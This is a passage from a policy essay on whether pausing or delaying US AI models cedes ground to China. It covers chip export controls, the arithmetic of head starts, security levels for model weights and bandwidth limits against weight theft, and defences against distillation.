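Supporters of restrictions must also answer the objection that slowing American companies lets Chinese ones overtake them. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, partly agrees. He wrote in September that democracies can slow development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that a longer slowdown would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

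The objection is much stronger against a pause in training than against a delayed release. If every model comes out 44 days after it is ready, the public stays 44 days behind and research continues. Pauses in training before each new model would add up, because each one would delay the start of the next generation.

Anthropic decided to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about 45% of Raschka's 93-day lead and 20% of a seven-month lead. The United States as a whole loses less than that, since OpenAI and Google can keep training while Anthropic waits. If all the American developers paused together, the lead would shrink by the full six weeks.

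In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer. Some of them wanted stricter chip controls first, to make the lead large enough. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation if nobody specifies how far.

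She also tests the reasons people give for expecting China to catch up quickly:

- **Talent.** Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and cheap power can't replace advanced chips that a company doesn't have.
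- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies rarely share their own data with one another, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

Qian makes a good case that none of these would change the outcome of a pause lasting a few months. She is less helpful to an official who has to choose how long the pause should last, because she doesn't name a safe lead either. A cautious official could use the shortest credible measurement, about three months, and check it again before extending the pause.

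China could also gain customers without catching up. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A software company in Brazil may prefer a Chinese model it can run on its own computers, even if the best American one is six months ahead. A 44-day delay probably matters little to that company, because it chose the Chinese model for price and independence. An American order that cut off all foreign users, as Commerce's letter to Anthropic did in June, would give it a much stronger reason to avoid American suppliers.

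### What chip controls would add

Chip controls slow foreign developers, whom the four instruments can't reach. Without enough advanced chips, a laboratory has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or wait for access to someone else's computers. Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory to be China's main constraint.

Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region, as one would expect if Chinese customers had lost access.

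The outlet forecasts that the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine if developers also block distillation. The rental rules are too recent for their effect to show up clearly in measurements of finished models. Chinese companies are also adapting. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, which will make it less dependent on American suppliers if the change succeeds.

In the head-start calculation, chip controls delay *O*, the day an equal open-weight model appears, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Suppose they delay it from day 120 to day 270. A 30-day review followed by a 14-day partner stage still gives a head start of 44 days, because the planned release comes before either date. A 180-day delay would give a head start of 180 days instead of 120, provided that American rivals also waited. Chip controls therefore extend the head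 start only under long restrictions.

They also do little against theft, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government with a few well-equipped data centres could use a stolen model for its own espionage, though it would need many more chips to offer the model to millions of people.

### Protecting the weights

A developer that can't protect its weights may lose its whole lead in a day. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. The third should stop most professional criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth should withstand the best-resourced state hackers. OpenAI and Anthropic were at the third level or slightly below, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). If that's correct, they could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage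 by a foreign state.

Some protections are simple to describe. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, a thief could copy it in

(8 × 10^12) / 10^10 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to 100 million bits a second, the same copy would take about 22 hours, and security staff would have a chance to notice. The limit hardly affects ordinary use, because a written answer is tiny compared with the weights. But a state could still recruit an employee, or steal the methods and train its own model, and neither requires copying a terabyte.

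Officials could check these protections during a pre-release review, but the weights would have existed for weeks by then. A condition on large training runs would be better timed, because the developer would have to secure its computers before they held any weights to steal.

Distillation needs different defences, because the copier uses the service as a customer would. A developer can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar requests, and can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning. Both are more effective if developers share what they know, because a copier blocked by one company can move to another. The developers are asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate on threats such as theft and distillation.

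The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American companies would share older capabilities while protecting their newest ones. This could win customers back from Chinese developers, but no release could be undone. The evaluators would have to judge whether defenders had finished their repairs, as well as whether rivals already offered something similar.
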